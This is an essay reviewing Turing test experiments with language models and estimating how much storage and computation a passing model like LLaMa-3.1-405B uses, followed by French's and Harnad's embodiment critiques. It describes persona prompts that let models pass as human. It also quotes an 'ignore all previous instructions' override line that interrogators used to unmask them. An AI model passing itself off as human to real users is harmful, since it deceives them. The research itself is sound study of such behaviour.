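Critics had two good reasons to reject this. The Conversation reported that the organisers set the pass mark at 30%, a figure Turing had given as a prediction rather than a criterion. The character also gave judges a reason to excuse poor English and gaps in knowledge. The sample was small too, so a score of 10 out of 30 is compatible with a true rate of about 19% to 51%.

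Language models did better, at first in a simpler game with one witness at a time. Wellyanto and colleagues describe an online version from 2023 in which more than 1.5 million people chatted for two minutes with a person or a model. Players who faced a model recognised it 60% of the time. In a separate experiment, GPT-4 convinced interrogators that it was human in 49.7% of games, while human witnesses were convincing in 66%. So a score near 50% in a one-witness game doesn't show that a machine is indistinguishable from a person, which is a good reason to prefer Turing's three-party game.

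### Three players, five minutes

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists then at the University of California San Diego, reported a three-party experiment in March 2025. The final version is *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026). They recruited 126 of the university's psychology undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website that finds paid participants for research. Each person played four rounds as interrogator and four as witness.

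The interrogator saw two chat windows side by side, one for a person and one for a machine, and wrote the first message in each. Messages could be up to 300 characters long. After at most five minutes, the interrogator decided which one was human, rated their confidence and gave a reason. The software delayed the machine's messages according to their length. Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games. A game typically lasted 4.2 minutes, with eight messages in each conversation, so the interrogator sent each witness only about four.

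The machines were ELIZA and three language models: GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 from OpenAI, and LLaMa-3.1-405B from Meta. Before each conversation, Jones and Bergen gave the language model one of two prompts, or sets of written instructions. In the shorter prompt, they told the model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human, and they included the rules and some recent news. The longer one added the persona of a young, rather introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. They had picked this persona after trying five prompts on seven models.

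| Machine | Win rate, undergraduates | Win rate, Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 won significantly more than half its games in both groups. LLaMa beat chance on Prolific but did not differ from chance among the undergraduates. Careless guessing would also produce win rates near 50%, so Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to check for it. Interrogators picked out the human in 77% of the games against ELIZA, so most of them were paying attention.

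ELIZA's score also shows that Turing's prediction is a low standard. On Prolific, the 1960s program came within three percentage points of the 30% he expected from a machine with a billion bits.

Five minutes may be too short for a fair trial, so Jones and Bergen ran the game again with 205 new people from Prolific. All 396 games lasted exactly fifteen minutes, and a typical conversation had 22 messages. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so the researchers used GPT-5 with the same persona. GPT-5 won 59% of its games, slightly more than chance would explain. LLaMa won 56%, and ELIZA fell to 17%.

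### A game with no time limit

A group in New Zealand got almost the opposite result. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) followed Turing's 1950 instructions as closely as possible. The group recruited students and staff at the University of Canterbury, but excluded computer scientists and philosophers because Turing did not want experts. The interrogator sat in one room and the human witness in another. Everyone practised first, and each person played only once. The interrogator could take as long as they liked, then used sticky notes to label one laptop "HUMAN" and the other "COMPUTER".

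The machine was GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023. Interrogators identified it correctly in 36 of 37 games, which took 14 minutes on average.

Temtsin and colleagues also ran the original game between a man and a woman, which gave them the comparison Turing's criterion requires. Interrogators were right in only 16 of those 37 games, after an average of 24 minutes. The men therefore fooled interrogators 57% of the time, while GPT-4-Turbo fooled them 3% of the time and so failed badly by Turing's criterion.

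The men's 57% success rate does not differ significantly from 50%, which suggests that chance is a reasonable substitute for the man-and-woman game in experiments that cannot include it. But with only 37 games, the men's true success rate could be anywhere from about 41% to 72%.

### Model, prompt or time?

Temtsin and colleagues suspect that short time limits explain the earlier passes. They point out that five minutes shared between two witnesses leaves little time for either, and that the time pressure may lead interrogators to ask simple questions. They also note that the models won by less in the fifteen-minute games than GPT-4.5 did in the five-minute games. But the two research groups also used different models and prompts. Some of Jones and Bergen's results come from changing one of these factors at a time.

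| What changed | What stayed the same | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Persona added to the prompt | GPT-4.5, 5 minutes | 36% to 73% |
| Persona added to the prompt | LLaMa, 5 minutes | 38% to 56% |
| GPT-4.5 instead of LLaMa | Persona, 5 minutes | 56% to 73% |
| GPT-4.5 instead of GPT-4o | No persona, 5 minutes | 21% to 36% |
| 15 minutes instead of 5 | LLaMa, persona, Prolific | 65% to 56% |

The prompt made the largest difference. Tripling the time may have lowered LLaMa's win rate by nine points, but a gap that size would arise by chance about one time in nine. Even if the effect is real, it is far too small to explain a win rate of 3%.

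Interrogators can also catch a weak machine in a short game. Temtsin and colleagues describe another experiment in which interrogators had seven minutes and caught ChatGPT-4 in nine games out of ten. In Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, interrogators caught GPT-4o 79% of the time when it wasn't given a persona.

GPT-4-Turbo's prompt probably hurt its performance. The model had to pose as a student at the University of Canterbury, answer in formal language, use at most two sentences and frequently make grammatical errors. Many people expect formal answers from a machine. The model also had to pause before each answer, which a language model cannot do by itself. If the software added no delay, speed alone could have exposed the machine. The interrogators also belonged to the university that the machine claimed to attend, so they could ask about life there. Jones and Bergen gave their models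 the current class schedule for the undergraduate games, but the models still did worse against undergraduates than against Prolific participants.

Temtsin and colleagues found no significant effect of duration in their own games, but this is weak evidence about machines. Only one machine game ended in a wrong verdict, which left almost no variation for duration to explain. They think repeating the experiment may not be worthwhile until several more generations of models have been released. That advice looks out of date, since GPT-4-Turbo was already several generations old when they revised the paper in August 2026. Running their procedure with a newer model and a persona prompt would do the most to settle the dispute.

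More conversation does not always help people identify a machine. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), people read online group discussions and tried to tell real discussions from ones a language model had written. They did best with discussions of eight posts and were close to chance at sixteen, perhaps because they lost focus. But they were only reading, whereas an interrogator can use extra time to ask better questions.

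### An hour in Finnish

Better evidence about time limits comes from Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*. They expected a model to fail in Finnish because models learn from much less Finnish text than English, and spoken Finnish differs greatly from the written language. In May 2026 they ran 36 games with ChatGPT 5.2 and no time limit. The games lasted 30 to 100 minutes. At the end, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided.

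Segersven and Henttonen described the experiment to the model and asked it to write a suitable prompt, rather than designing a persona themselves. It suggested an ordinary Finn aged 18 to 35 who types quickly on a phone, forgets details and sometimes dodges questions. This weakens the objection that models pass the test because of the researchers' ingenuity. It also shows that a model can work out how to seem human when asked, though Jones and Bergen's models did not do so reliably from the short prompt.

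The software gave the machine one unfair advantage, the rough length of the human's answer, so that length would not reveal which was the machine. A witness in a separate room could not know this. The long games also contained only about five questions each, because every participant was answering another player's questions at the same time. The 33 definite verdicts are too few for a precise result, and the true win rate could be anywhere from about a third to two-thirds. Even so, judges who had half an hour or more did much worse than those in New Zealand.

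Other formats have given mixed results. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) put 17 people and 19 language models into group discussions in which everyone was both witness and judge. People sometimes mistook models for humans, but human writing remained partly recognisable.

### Passing for one particular person

In Turing's test the machine may invent any life story, but in the Personal Imitation Game, which Wellyanto and colleagues devised, it has to pass for somebody the interrogator knows. They first tried the game with groups of three friends, one of whom imitated another. The interrogator picked the right friend in 17 of 30 games, so people found it hard to tell even their friends apart.

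They then built a machine to imitate the paper's lead author. It used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and could search more than 400,000 messages he had exchanged over about ten years. Its prompt included a personality test, a description of his writing style and a short autobiography. Twenty of his friends played without knowing that a machine was involved.

When the machine and one of the man's friends both pretended to be him, interrogators chose the machine in 7 of 10 games. When it played against the man himself, they chose it in 7 of 20 (35%). Neither result differs significantly from chance, but so few games could reveal only a very large difference.

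The rules made the machine's task easier. Players had to discuss a set problem, such as getting a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper, and could not ask personal questions unrelated to it. Otherwise, a single question about a shared holiday might have exposed the machine in many games. The interviews afterwards are more informative than the scores. Friends complained of too many emojis, repeated phrases and summaries of what others had just said. One had called the supposed friend incompetent during the game and grew suspicious when he didn't push back. When asked, six of the twenty said they had suspected a machine.

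### What interrogators asked

Turing imagined interrogators asking about sonnets, sums and chess, but Jones and Bergen's interrogators mostly made small talk. They asked about the witness's day, job or other personal details in 61% of games, and about opinions, feelings, humour and experiences in 50%. They asked whether the witness was human in 19% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%.

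The reasons interrogators gave for their verdicts follow the same pattern. The most common, at 27%, concerned style, such as a typo or a casual phrase. Another 23% concerned how the conversation flowed. Many said only that they had a feeling. Neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots made people consistently better at the game.

Interrogators did best when they typed something strange, such as random letters, or tried to override the machine's instructions with a line like "ignore all previous instructions". Few people did either, and those who did may have been better interrogators anyway. Questions about human experiences such as being in love, which models' training data covers extensively, were among the least useful.

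Interrogators were unusually accurate when they judged a witness human for not knowing something. Turing had expected machines to make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic to pass as human, but a modern model has to hide its knowledge of almost everything. Some interrogators judged ELIZA human because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be a modern chatbot.

In Finland, judges in 23 exchanges treated colloquial language as evidence of a human author. They were right in 2, wrong in 15 and undecided in 6. Judges did somewhat better when they looked for memories, tastes and a personal history. Segersven and Henttonen note that language had been the most reliable clue in earlier experiments, where people from one social group pretended to belong to another.

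Conversation about a specialised subject can also reveal a machine. Segersven and Henttonen cite a 2025 test among rock climbers, in which a model got the facts and the slang right but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training.

### Does a pass show intelligence?

The questions people chose to ask limit what these results can prove. Shieber's argument depends on unpredictable questions, and small talk is very predictable. Getting through four friendly messages shows that a machine can be pleasant and consistent, but it doesn't show much about whether the machine can reason. Tests designed to measure reasoning provide better evidence of that.

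Jones and Bergen accept much of this. They conclude that the game measures how humanlike a witness seems, and that intelligence alone no longer makes a machine seem human. But they deny that the models won by superficial tricks. They argue that a machine may lose for a superficial reason, but to win half its games it has to seem more human than the real person. This is a fair reply to comparisons with Eugene Goostman, whose persona excused its failings. It is weaker as an argument about intelligence, because the real person may have been bored or terse. Jones and Bergen wonder whether people would have matched GPT-4.5 if they had also been told to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

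A win rate of 73% also means that the machine was distinguishable from people, because an interrogator who reversed every verdict would have been right 73% of the time. The conversations contained clues to which participant was the machine, but interrogators usually drew the wrong conclusion from them.

Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, measured how much of this information people miss. They collected written answers to questions about short stories involving deception, irony or misunderstanding, and showed more than 3,800 people pairs of answers, one human and one machine. A simple statistical program that used features such as length, typos and punctuation could separate human answers from GPT-4's 98% of the time, and from GPT-5's about 92% of the time. People did better than chance, but found GPT-5's answers much harder to identify than GPT-4's. GPT-5 was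 a much better judge than they were.

This experiment used single answers, without follow-up questions. Still, it suggests that passing depends partly on the limits of human judges. GPT-5's answers were distributed differently from human answers, which fits Mahoney's view that a machine can pass without predicting people perfectly.

The philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport doubts that there is a single test to pass. His *Has AI Succeeded?* (2026) borrows Daniel Dennett's distinction between "friendly conversation", in which an ordinary person has no particular wish to catch the machine, and "aggressive probing" by an expert. He thinks language models pass the first and fail the second. He also argues that what intelligence really is matters less than whether people take a machine to be intelligent. That may be true of how society treats machines, but it does not help determine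 how much computation intelligence needs.

Temtsin and colleagues trust the test more. They regard a pass under Turing's own rules as evidence of humanlike intelligence, but deny that any machine has achieved one. Segersven and Henttonen think the test shows whether a machine can pass as a member of a particular community. They add that critics who call this surface mimicry underestimate the competence it takes.

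A failed test doesn't show that a machine is too small. GPT-4.5 was judged to be the human 36% of the time without the persona prompt and 73% of the time with it, using the same parameters. The longer prompt gave the model slightly more text to process, but it mainly changed how the model used abilities it already had.

### Which standards have machines met?

| Standard | Met? | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
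| Turing's prediction: 30% in five minutes | Yes | GPT-4.5 won 73%, and two models without a persona won 36% and 38% |
| Half of all games, with ordinary interrogators and up to 15 minutes | Yes, with a persona | GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and LLaMa |
| Turing's 1950 criterion | Probably | These models won 56% to 73%, and men imitating women won 57% in a different study |
| Turing's 1952 jury | Probably | Interrogators judged GPT-4o human in 77% of one-witness games |
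| Kurzweil–Kapor wager | Not yet tried | None |
| Several hours with an expert | Not shown | None with recent models |

The two entries marked "probably" depend on combining evidence from different experiments. Nobody seems to have run the man-and-woman game alongside a game with a model that does well, so the criterion hasn't been tested directly. The jury result comes from individual interrogators in 63 games, and Turing never said what proportion of a jury would be "considerable". His jurors could also discuss the witness with one another, which might help them notice more.

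The largest gap is the lack of expert questioning of today's models. The Loebner judges were experts, but the competition ended before these models existed. Later evidence suggests that a skilled interrogator would do better than Jones and Bergen's volunteers. Odd messages and attempts to override the prompt seem to work, and a statistical program can find differences in style that most people overlook. But developers could train a model to resist such tricks and punctuate more like a person, so an expert's advantage might not last.

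The rules in *A Wager on the Turing Test* give each judge two hours with each candidate, eight times as long as the longest games Jones and Bergen ran. On the forecasting site Metaculus, Matthew_Barnett (2020) asked whether a machine would win the bet for Kurzweil (*Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*). Forecasters have put the chance at 85%. On a separate question about a long test with well-informed, adversarial judges, their median date was May 2029.

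## How much computation did the machines that passed use?

OpenAI has not published the sizes of GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, so outsiders cannot say exactly how much computation they used to pass. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* offers an indirect way to estimate the size of such models from how many facts they can recall. LLaMa-3.1-405B is a better example because Meta released the model and described it in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). With a persona prompt, LLaMa-3.1-405B won 56% of its five-minute games.

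### Storage

LLaMa has 405 billion parameters. Meta trained it with sixteen bits for each, so they occupy

405 × 10<sup>9</sup> × 16 ≈ 6.5 × 10<sup>12</sup> bits

or 810 gigabytes. This is about 6,500 times Turing's billion bits, and 650 times the lowest figure he gave for the whole brain. It is still only about 1% of the 5 × 10<sup>14</sup> bits that the brain's synapses might hold.

The copy of LLaMa that played the games may have taken up less memory. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) report running it as "405B-Instruct-Turbo" through an outside provider, but they don't give the number of bits per parameter. Providers often round parameters to eight bits to save memory, which would halve the total. Even at four bits, LLaMa would take up 1,600 times Turing's figure.

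The model also needs working space, because it saves some intermediate results for every token it reads to avoid recalculating them. LLaMa has 126 layers, and each saves two lists of 1,024 numbers per token, which comes to about four million bits. A short conversation of 2,000 tokens, including the prompt, therefore takes about 8 × 10<sup>9</sup> bits. This is eight times the total storage Turing allowed, which included working space because he counted a clerk's scratch paper as part of the store.

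Much of LLaMa's storage probably holds things that a witness never needs. At two bits per parameter, the model can store about 8 × 10<sup>11</sup> bits of facts, or 800 times Landauer's estimate of what an adult remembers. Only about half of its training text was general knowledge. Another quarter was mathematics and reasoning, 17% was computer code, and 8% was in languages other than English. An interrogator who asks about the witness's weekend will not test much of this knowledge.

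### The cost of one conversation

For each token that LLaMa reads or writes, it uses nearly every parameter once. It multiplies the parameter by another number and adds the result to a running total, which makes two FLOP:

2 × 405 × 10<sup>9</sup> ≈ 8.1 × 10<sup>11</sup> FLOP per token

*LIMINAL* (2025), a study of how fast hardware can run language models, lists LLaMa's operations, and this factor of two appears in all the large terms. The list also includes relating each token to the earlier ones, which the simple rule leaves out. For a token with 2,000 others before it, this adds about 1.7 × 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP, or 2%. The addition would matter for a text as long as a book, but not for a five-minute chat.

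A typical game had eight messages in each conversation, and no message could exceed 300 characters. Meta reports an average of 3.94 characters per token in English, so the messages came to 600 tokens at most. The prompt, with its persona, rules and recent news, might take another 1,400. For a total of 2,000 tokens, the whole conversation costs

8.1 × 10<sup>11</sup> × 2,000 ≈ 1.6 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP

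The actual amount of computation depends partly on the provider's software. If it saved no intermediate results and reprocessed everything before each of the model's four replies, it would process about 7,000 tokens instead of 2,000. Longer games add little computation. The fifteen-minute games had a median of 22 messages per conversation, or at most 1,700 tokens, which would raise the total to about 2.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP with the same prompt.

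Meta trained LLaMa on H100s, specialised chips that each averaged about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s during the main run. At that speed, one chip could do all the arithmetic for a five-minute game in four seconds. But the parameters take up 810 gigabytes at sixteen bits each, and an H100 has only 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding them takes at least eleven chips. The chips also have to read all the parameters for every token the model writes. Providers make this affordable by serving many users at once, so that one pass through the parameters produces a token for each user.

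### Compared with a brain

The typical game lasted 4.2 minutes, or 252 seconds. In that time, a brain that does 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s would do about 2.5 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP, roughly 160 times as much as LLaMa. The next table shows the brain's computation divided by LLaMa's for other estimates of the brain's FLOP/s and other token counts.

| Brain's speed | 600 tokens (messages only) | 2,000 tokens (with prompt) | 7,000 tokens (rereading each time) |
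|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s | 5 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s | 520 | 160 | 44 |
| 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s | 52,000 | 16,000 | 4,400 |

LLaMa uses less computation than the brain in every case but one. Nearly all of the spread comes from uncertainty about how much the brain computes, so counting tokens more carefully would hardly narrow it.

The brain also handles vision, breathing and balance, so comparing LLaMa with a whole brain overstates the computation a person uses for conversation. If conversation uses a tenth of the brain's computation, the middle estimate falls to 2.5 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, or 16 times LLaMa's. Under the same assumption, the lowest estimate implies that LLaMa used about six times as much computation as the person. LLaMa probably used less than the person, but the evidence is not conclusive.

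The model's own rate is more certain. It used 1.6 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP over the whole game, an average of 6 × 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP/s, which is slightly below the bottom of Carlsmith's range for the brain. So about 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s is enough for a short conversation that ordinary people cannot tell from one with a human, however much computation the brain uses.

### The cost of training

A model that has finished training is like an adult who has finished school, and most of LLaMa's computation came earlier. Training takes about three times as much work per token as running, because the computer also has to calculate how to adjust each parameter. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a study of training data, uses the standard rule of six FLOP per parameter per token. For the 15.6 trillion tokens of LLaMa's training text, that gives

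6 × 405 × 10<sup>9</sup> × 15.6 × 10<sup>12</sup> ≈ 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP

which matches the figure Meta published. It would take about 67 days on 16,384 H100s at their average speed, and it equals the running cost of more than 20 billion five-minute games.

A brain running at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s does about 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in its first thirty years, so LLaMa's training took about 40 times as much computation. If the brain runs at 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s, the ratio is 4,000. If it runs at 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s, it does more than twice as much computation in those thirty years as LLaMa's training took.

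The difference in the amount of language is much larger. A child who hears 15,000 words a day has heard about 100 million by the age of eighteen. LLaMa's training text contained roughly 12 trillion words, or 120,000 times as many. People learn to converse from far less language than any current training method requires. They also see and touch what the words refer to, and they can ask questions. The brain may also do more computation per word. Dividing eighteen years of computation at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s by 100 million words gives about 6 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per word, nearly 2,000 times what LLaMa's training used, though much of that computation has nothing to do with language.

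Turing hoped that teaching a machine would take about as much work as teaching a child. The machines that passed needed far more words than a child does, but they may have taken less of teachers' time, because the text already existed and the machines trained on it without a teacher present.

### Does evolution count?

Comparing LLaMa's training with thirty years of one person's life leaves out evolution. A child is born with a brain that natural selection has shaped over hundreds of millions of years, while LLaMa's parameters started as random numbers. If the human total included the computation done by all those ancestral nervous systems, it would far exceed what Meta used.

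But people cannot have inherited much detailed knowledge through evolution. The human genome has about three billion letters, each with four possible values, so it holds at most 6 × 10<sup>9</sup> bits. That is less than a thousandth of LLaMa's storage, and the genome has to describe the rest of the body as well as the brain. A child inherits something closer to a good design for learning. In Turing's analogy with the child machine, evolution corresponds to the research that led to LLaMa's design. Meta's part of that research included trial runs on models with 40 million to 16 billion parameters. These runs used at most 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP each and helped Meta choose LLaMa's size.

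LLaMa learned from text written by people, whose brains were also products of evolution. If we count evolution in the child's computation, we should therefore count it in LLaMa's too, along with the lifetimes of thought that went into the text. It makes more sense to leave evolution out when asking how much computation it takes to produce one more speaker in a world that already has people and books. Producing the first speaker from nothing is a different problem, which no language model has solved.

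### How small could a passing model be?

A model of LLaMa's size can pass the test, but a smaller one might pass too. Finding the minimum would require running the three-party game with models that differ in size but have the same design, training and prompt. Nobody seems to have done this. Jones and Bergen tried seven language models before their main experiment and chose LLaMa and GPT-4.5 because they did best, but that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, since models from different companies differ in many other ways.

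ELIZA used the least computation. Weizenbaum wrote it for an IBM 7094, whose main memory held about 1.2 million bits, so it used at most about a thousandth of the storage Turing allowed. It contains almost no knowledge, and it won only 23% of its five-minute games. Yet without a persona prompt, neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 did significantly better than ELIZA, although both are far larger. Judges can recognize a large model as a machine when it answers like a helpful assistant, and adding parameters doesn't change that.

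Four studies of smaller models suggest the same thing, though none is a proper Turing test of the effect of size. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* tested four models with 7 to 20 billion parameters in three-minute group chats. People were right 64% of the time about the 14-billion-parameter model and 74% about the largest, and their accuracy showed no clear link to size. With 17 participants, the study could have detected only a strong link. The models were often recognizable because they wrote too much. Human messages averaged 5.3 words, and the models' messages were more than three times as long.

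In *HAL*, Hasan, Zhao and Hoque (2026) trained models to seem human. They had GPT-5 read transcripts of Jones and Bergen's games and describe how the people differed from the machines. From this they built a score with sixteen traits, in which keeping replies brief and casual carried the most weight. They trained seven models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, to prefer higher-scoring conversations. How much a model improved had no clear relationship to its size. Making a model that can already talk seem human apparently takes little extra computation. The final training runs for all seven models took 48.5 hours of H100 time in total, which is at most 2 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, or about 200,000 times less than Meta used to train LLaMa.

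Hasan and colleagues also asked 69 people to play a doctor, chat with two machines posing as patients, and say which seemed more human. Their 14-billion-parameter model scored 62% with extra training and 54% without it, while OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scored 34%. Because no human patient took part, these scores only compare machines with one another and do not show that a model of this size would pass.

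The other two studies used statistics in place of human judges. Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, had nine models write one-sentence replies to social media posts and trained a program to tell them from real replies. Most of the models had 4 to 8 billion parameters, and one with 70 billion was no more humanlike than the rest. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) compared the grammar and vocabulary of seven models with human writing of several kinds. Size did not determine the result, and models with 8 and 27 billion parameters did relatively well. Both methods detect differences in style well, but they would miss a witness who forgets what she said two minutes ago, the kind of mistake one would expect from a model that is too small.

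Understanding improves with size, up to a point. Hasan and colleagues tested their models' reasoning about emotions. Before the extra training, scores on the part about understanding emotions rose from 1% at 1 billion parameters to 21% at 8 billion, 38% at 14 billion and 50% at 32 billion, and then levelled off. Meta's Llama models show a similar flattening on a broad set of exam questions, where the versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters scored 69%, 84% and 87%. The 70-billion model gets most of the improvement with about a sixth of the largest model's parameters, and it could plausibly pass Turing's test with a good prompt.

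Newer models also do more with the same number of parameters. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports in its *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* that the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics card trail the strongest models by a year or less. This finding rests partly on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two replies. A high-end consumer card has about 32 gigabytes of memory, or 2.6 × 10<sup>11</sup> bits, which is a twenty-fifth of what LLaMa needs at sixteen bits per parameter. LLaMa came out in July 2024, so models that match it on such measures have probably fitted on such a card since 2025.

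Falling prices also suggest that matching LLaMa now takes less computation. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the cost of a given level of performance on standard tests was falling by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) put the fall at about 13-fold a year. If the computation needed to match LLaMa had fallen by a factor of 5 to 13 every year since its release, a model that uses between one and nine billion parameters per token would now be enough. This estimate is too optimistic, because prices also fall when chips get cheaper or companies accept smaller profits. The tests used to measure performance also reward correct answers, while a witness in Turing's game often does better by not knowing the answer.

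| Program | Bits of storage | Multiple of Turing's billion | Result with human judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELIZA | At most 1.2 × 10<sup>6</sup> | 0.001 | Failed |
| 125 million parameters at 8 bits | 10<sup>9</sup> | 1 | No known test |
| 14 billion parameters at 4 bits | 5.6 × 10<sup>10</sup> | 56 | Similar models beat GPT-4o-mini, but had no human opponent |
| Largest model for a 32-gigabyte card | 2.6 × 10<sup>11</sup> | 260 | No known test |
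| LLaMa at 16 bits | 6.5 × 10<sup>12</sup> | 6,500 | Passed |

Small models also take less computation to train. *ÜberWeb* estimates that training Qwen3-8B, a Chinese model with eight billion parameters, took 1.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, about as much as a brain at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s does in 54 years. But developers often use a large model to improve a small one, as Meta did with the smaller versions of LLaMa, so part of the large model's training computation should arguably be counted toward the small one's.

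### Turing's two guesses

Turing's guess of a billion bits of storage is better than it looks. A program with 6,500 times as much, 6.5 trillion bits, passes, but one with a million bits fails, and a billion is close to the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale. A billion bits does look too small for winning half of all games, since even at four bits per parameter, the model that scored 1% on understanding emotions would need four times that much. With current methods, 30 to 300 times Turing's figure seems more likely. But he predicted a win rate of only 30%, which even ELIZA nearly reached on Prolific. A small language model with a good persona might well reach that rate within a billion bits, and the experiment would be cheap to run.

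His guess that computers were already fast enough was much further off. LLaMa does about 8 × 10<sup>14</sup> multiplications in a five-minute game. The ACE, the computer Turing had designed, would have taken two milliseconds for each multiplication, or about 50,000 years in total. Even a model small enough to fit in a billion bits would have taken the ACE about 16 years.

Turing expected a machine to consult a small part of its store for each reply, as a clerk looks up one page of a rulebook, whereas LLaMa uses its entire store for every token. Some newer models are closer to what he imagined. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the largest of the four models in the Turing Hotel, uses fewer than four billion of its 21 billion parameters for each token. Even a program that used only a hundredth of a billion-bit store for each token would have needed about two months on the ACE for a five-minute conversation.

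## Can conversation be separated from perception and movement?

LLaMa's computation totals cover only reading and writing text, because Meta released it without the ability to see, hear or move. Turing thought a test of thinking could leave those abilities out. But if people rely on their bodies to understand words, a machine might need some of the same abilities to talk like them, and the computation those abilities require. Two critics argued this around 1990, and language models now provide a partial test of their argument.

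### Flugblogs for breakfast

In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, French (1990) agreed that a machine that passed Turing's test would be intelligent. But he thought only something that had experienced the world as people do could pass, so he denied that anyone could build such a machine in the foreseeable future.

His argument relies on associations that people pick up without noticing. He proposed timing how fast witnesses recognise words, and also asking questions that need no measuring equipment. Before the game, the interrogator asks some people to rate 50 to 100 ideas from 0 to 10, such as how plausible "Flugblogs" is as the name of a breakfast cereal, or "Flugly" as a child's name for a teddy bear or as the surname of a glamorous film star. During the game, she asks both witnesses the same questions and decides that the one whose ratings are closer to the averages is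 the human.

The invented word "Flugblogs" is a terrible name for a cereal because it brings to mind words like "ugly", "thug", "blob" and "bog". "Flugly" also contains "ugly", but it sounds like "snugly" and "cuddly" too, so it suits a teddy bear. A machine cannot look up either word. Programmers could poll people and store the answers, but an interrogator can always invent another word, and the lookup-table machine fails for the same reason.

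Familiar words also work. French suggested rating dry leaves as hiding places, pens as weapons and grand pianos as wheelbarrows. No definition of dry leaves includes the fact that children hide in piles of them, but most people make the connection at once. French thought the leaves might get a 4.

French did not think the rules could ban such questions, because jokes, advertising slogans, lines of poetry and Turing's own question about comparing someone to a summer's day all depend on the same associations. He also argued that these associations depend on the body. He imagined a being exactly like us except that its eyes are on its knees. It would experience long trousers, bicycles and crowded corridors very differently, and a careful interrogator could discover this from its typed answers, although nobody thinks the position of the eyes matters to intelligence.

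Robert French compared Turing's test to a "Seagull Test" for flight, invented by two imaginary philosophers on an island where seagulls are the only flying animals. A machine passes if the philosophers cannot tell it from a seagull on a radar screen. Any machine that passes can fly, but some machines that can fly, such as helicopters, would fail.

French's scoring rule helps the machine more than he acknowledged. People disagree about such ratings, so the human witness won't match the averages either, and the machine only has to come closer to them than that one person does. Suppose people typically differ from the average by two points per question, and the machine by one and a half. Over 100 questions, the machine would come closer more than 99% of the time, and the interrogator would mistake it for the human. An interrogator could counter this by choosing questions on which nearly everyone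 agrees, such as the one about the film star's surname.

A machine can also learn associations from text, though French assumed it would get them either from programmers or from living a human life. Long before today's language models, a simple program answered a sample of his questions using word statistics from a search engine that covered about 350 million web pages. People write about hiding in leaves, so web pages contain that association even though dictionaries omit it.

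### Learning from a dictionary

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad thought the typed test was too narrow. *Other Bodies, Other Minds* (Harnad, 1991) compares a machine that knows only words to someone trying to learn a language using only a dictionary written in that language. Each definition leads to more unknown words, so the learner never finds out what any of them mean. Harnad calls this the symbol grounding problem and concludes that some words must get their meaning from contact with the things they name.

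Stevan Harnad proposed a Total Turing Test. To pass, a robot must do everything that people can do with objects and other people, so well that people cannot tell its behaviour from a human's. Its appearance does not count, but it must be able, for example, to recognise a cup, pick it up and talk about it.

Part of Harnad's case is about minds. Searle's Chinese room suggests that a program could converse by manipulating symbols without understanding them. Harnad argued that a seeing robot escapes this objection. For the objection to apply, Searle would have to do all the robot's internal work himself without seeing anything. He would leave out part of the machine if he used only the symbols from its cameras, but if he did the cameras' job by looking at the scene, he would be seeing.

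Harnad's other claim matters more for how much computation the test requires. He doubted that a machine could pass even the typed test without the abilities a robot needs, although it might never use them during the test. He pointed out that many species can perceive and act without language, but he knew of none that has language without being able to perceive and act. He found it hard to imagine a machine chatting coherently about objects "till doomsday" if it had never encountered any.

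Hauser (1993), in *Reaping the Whirlwind*, found the reasons Harnad gave for the stronger test unconvincing and in conflict with Harnad's own view of consciousness. Harnad held that private experience is the only evidence of consciousness, so no behaviour can make it even probable that someone else has a mind. If so, we should learn no more about a robot's mind by watching it pick up a cup than by reading its messages.

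French rejected the robot test for a different reason. In *Peeking Behind the Screen* (2000), he argued that a harder test is unnecessary because typed questions can already reveal physical differences. He thought only a physical, social and behavioural copy of a human could pass the typed test.

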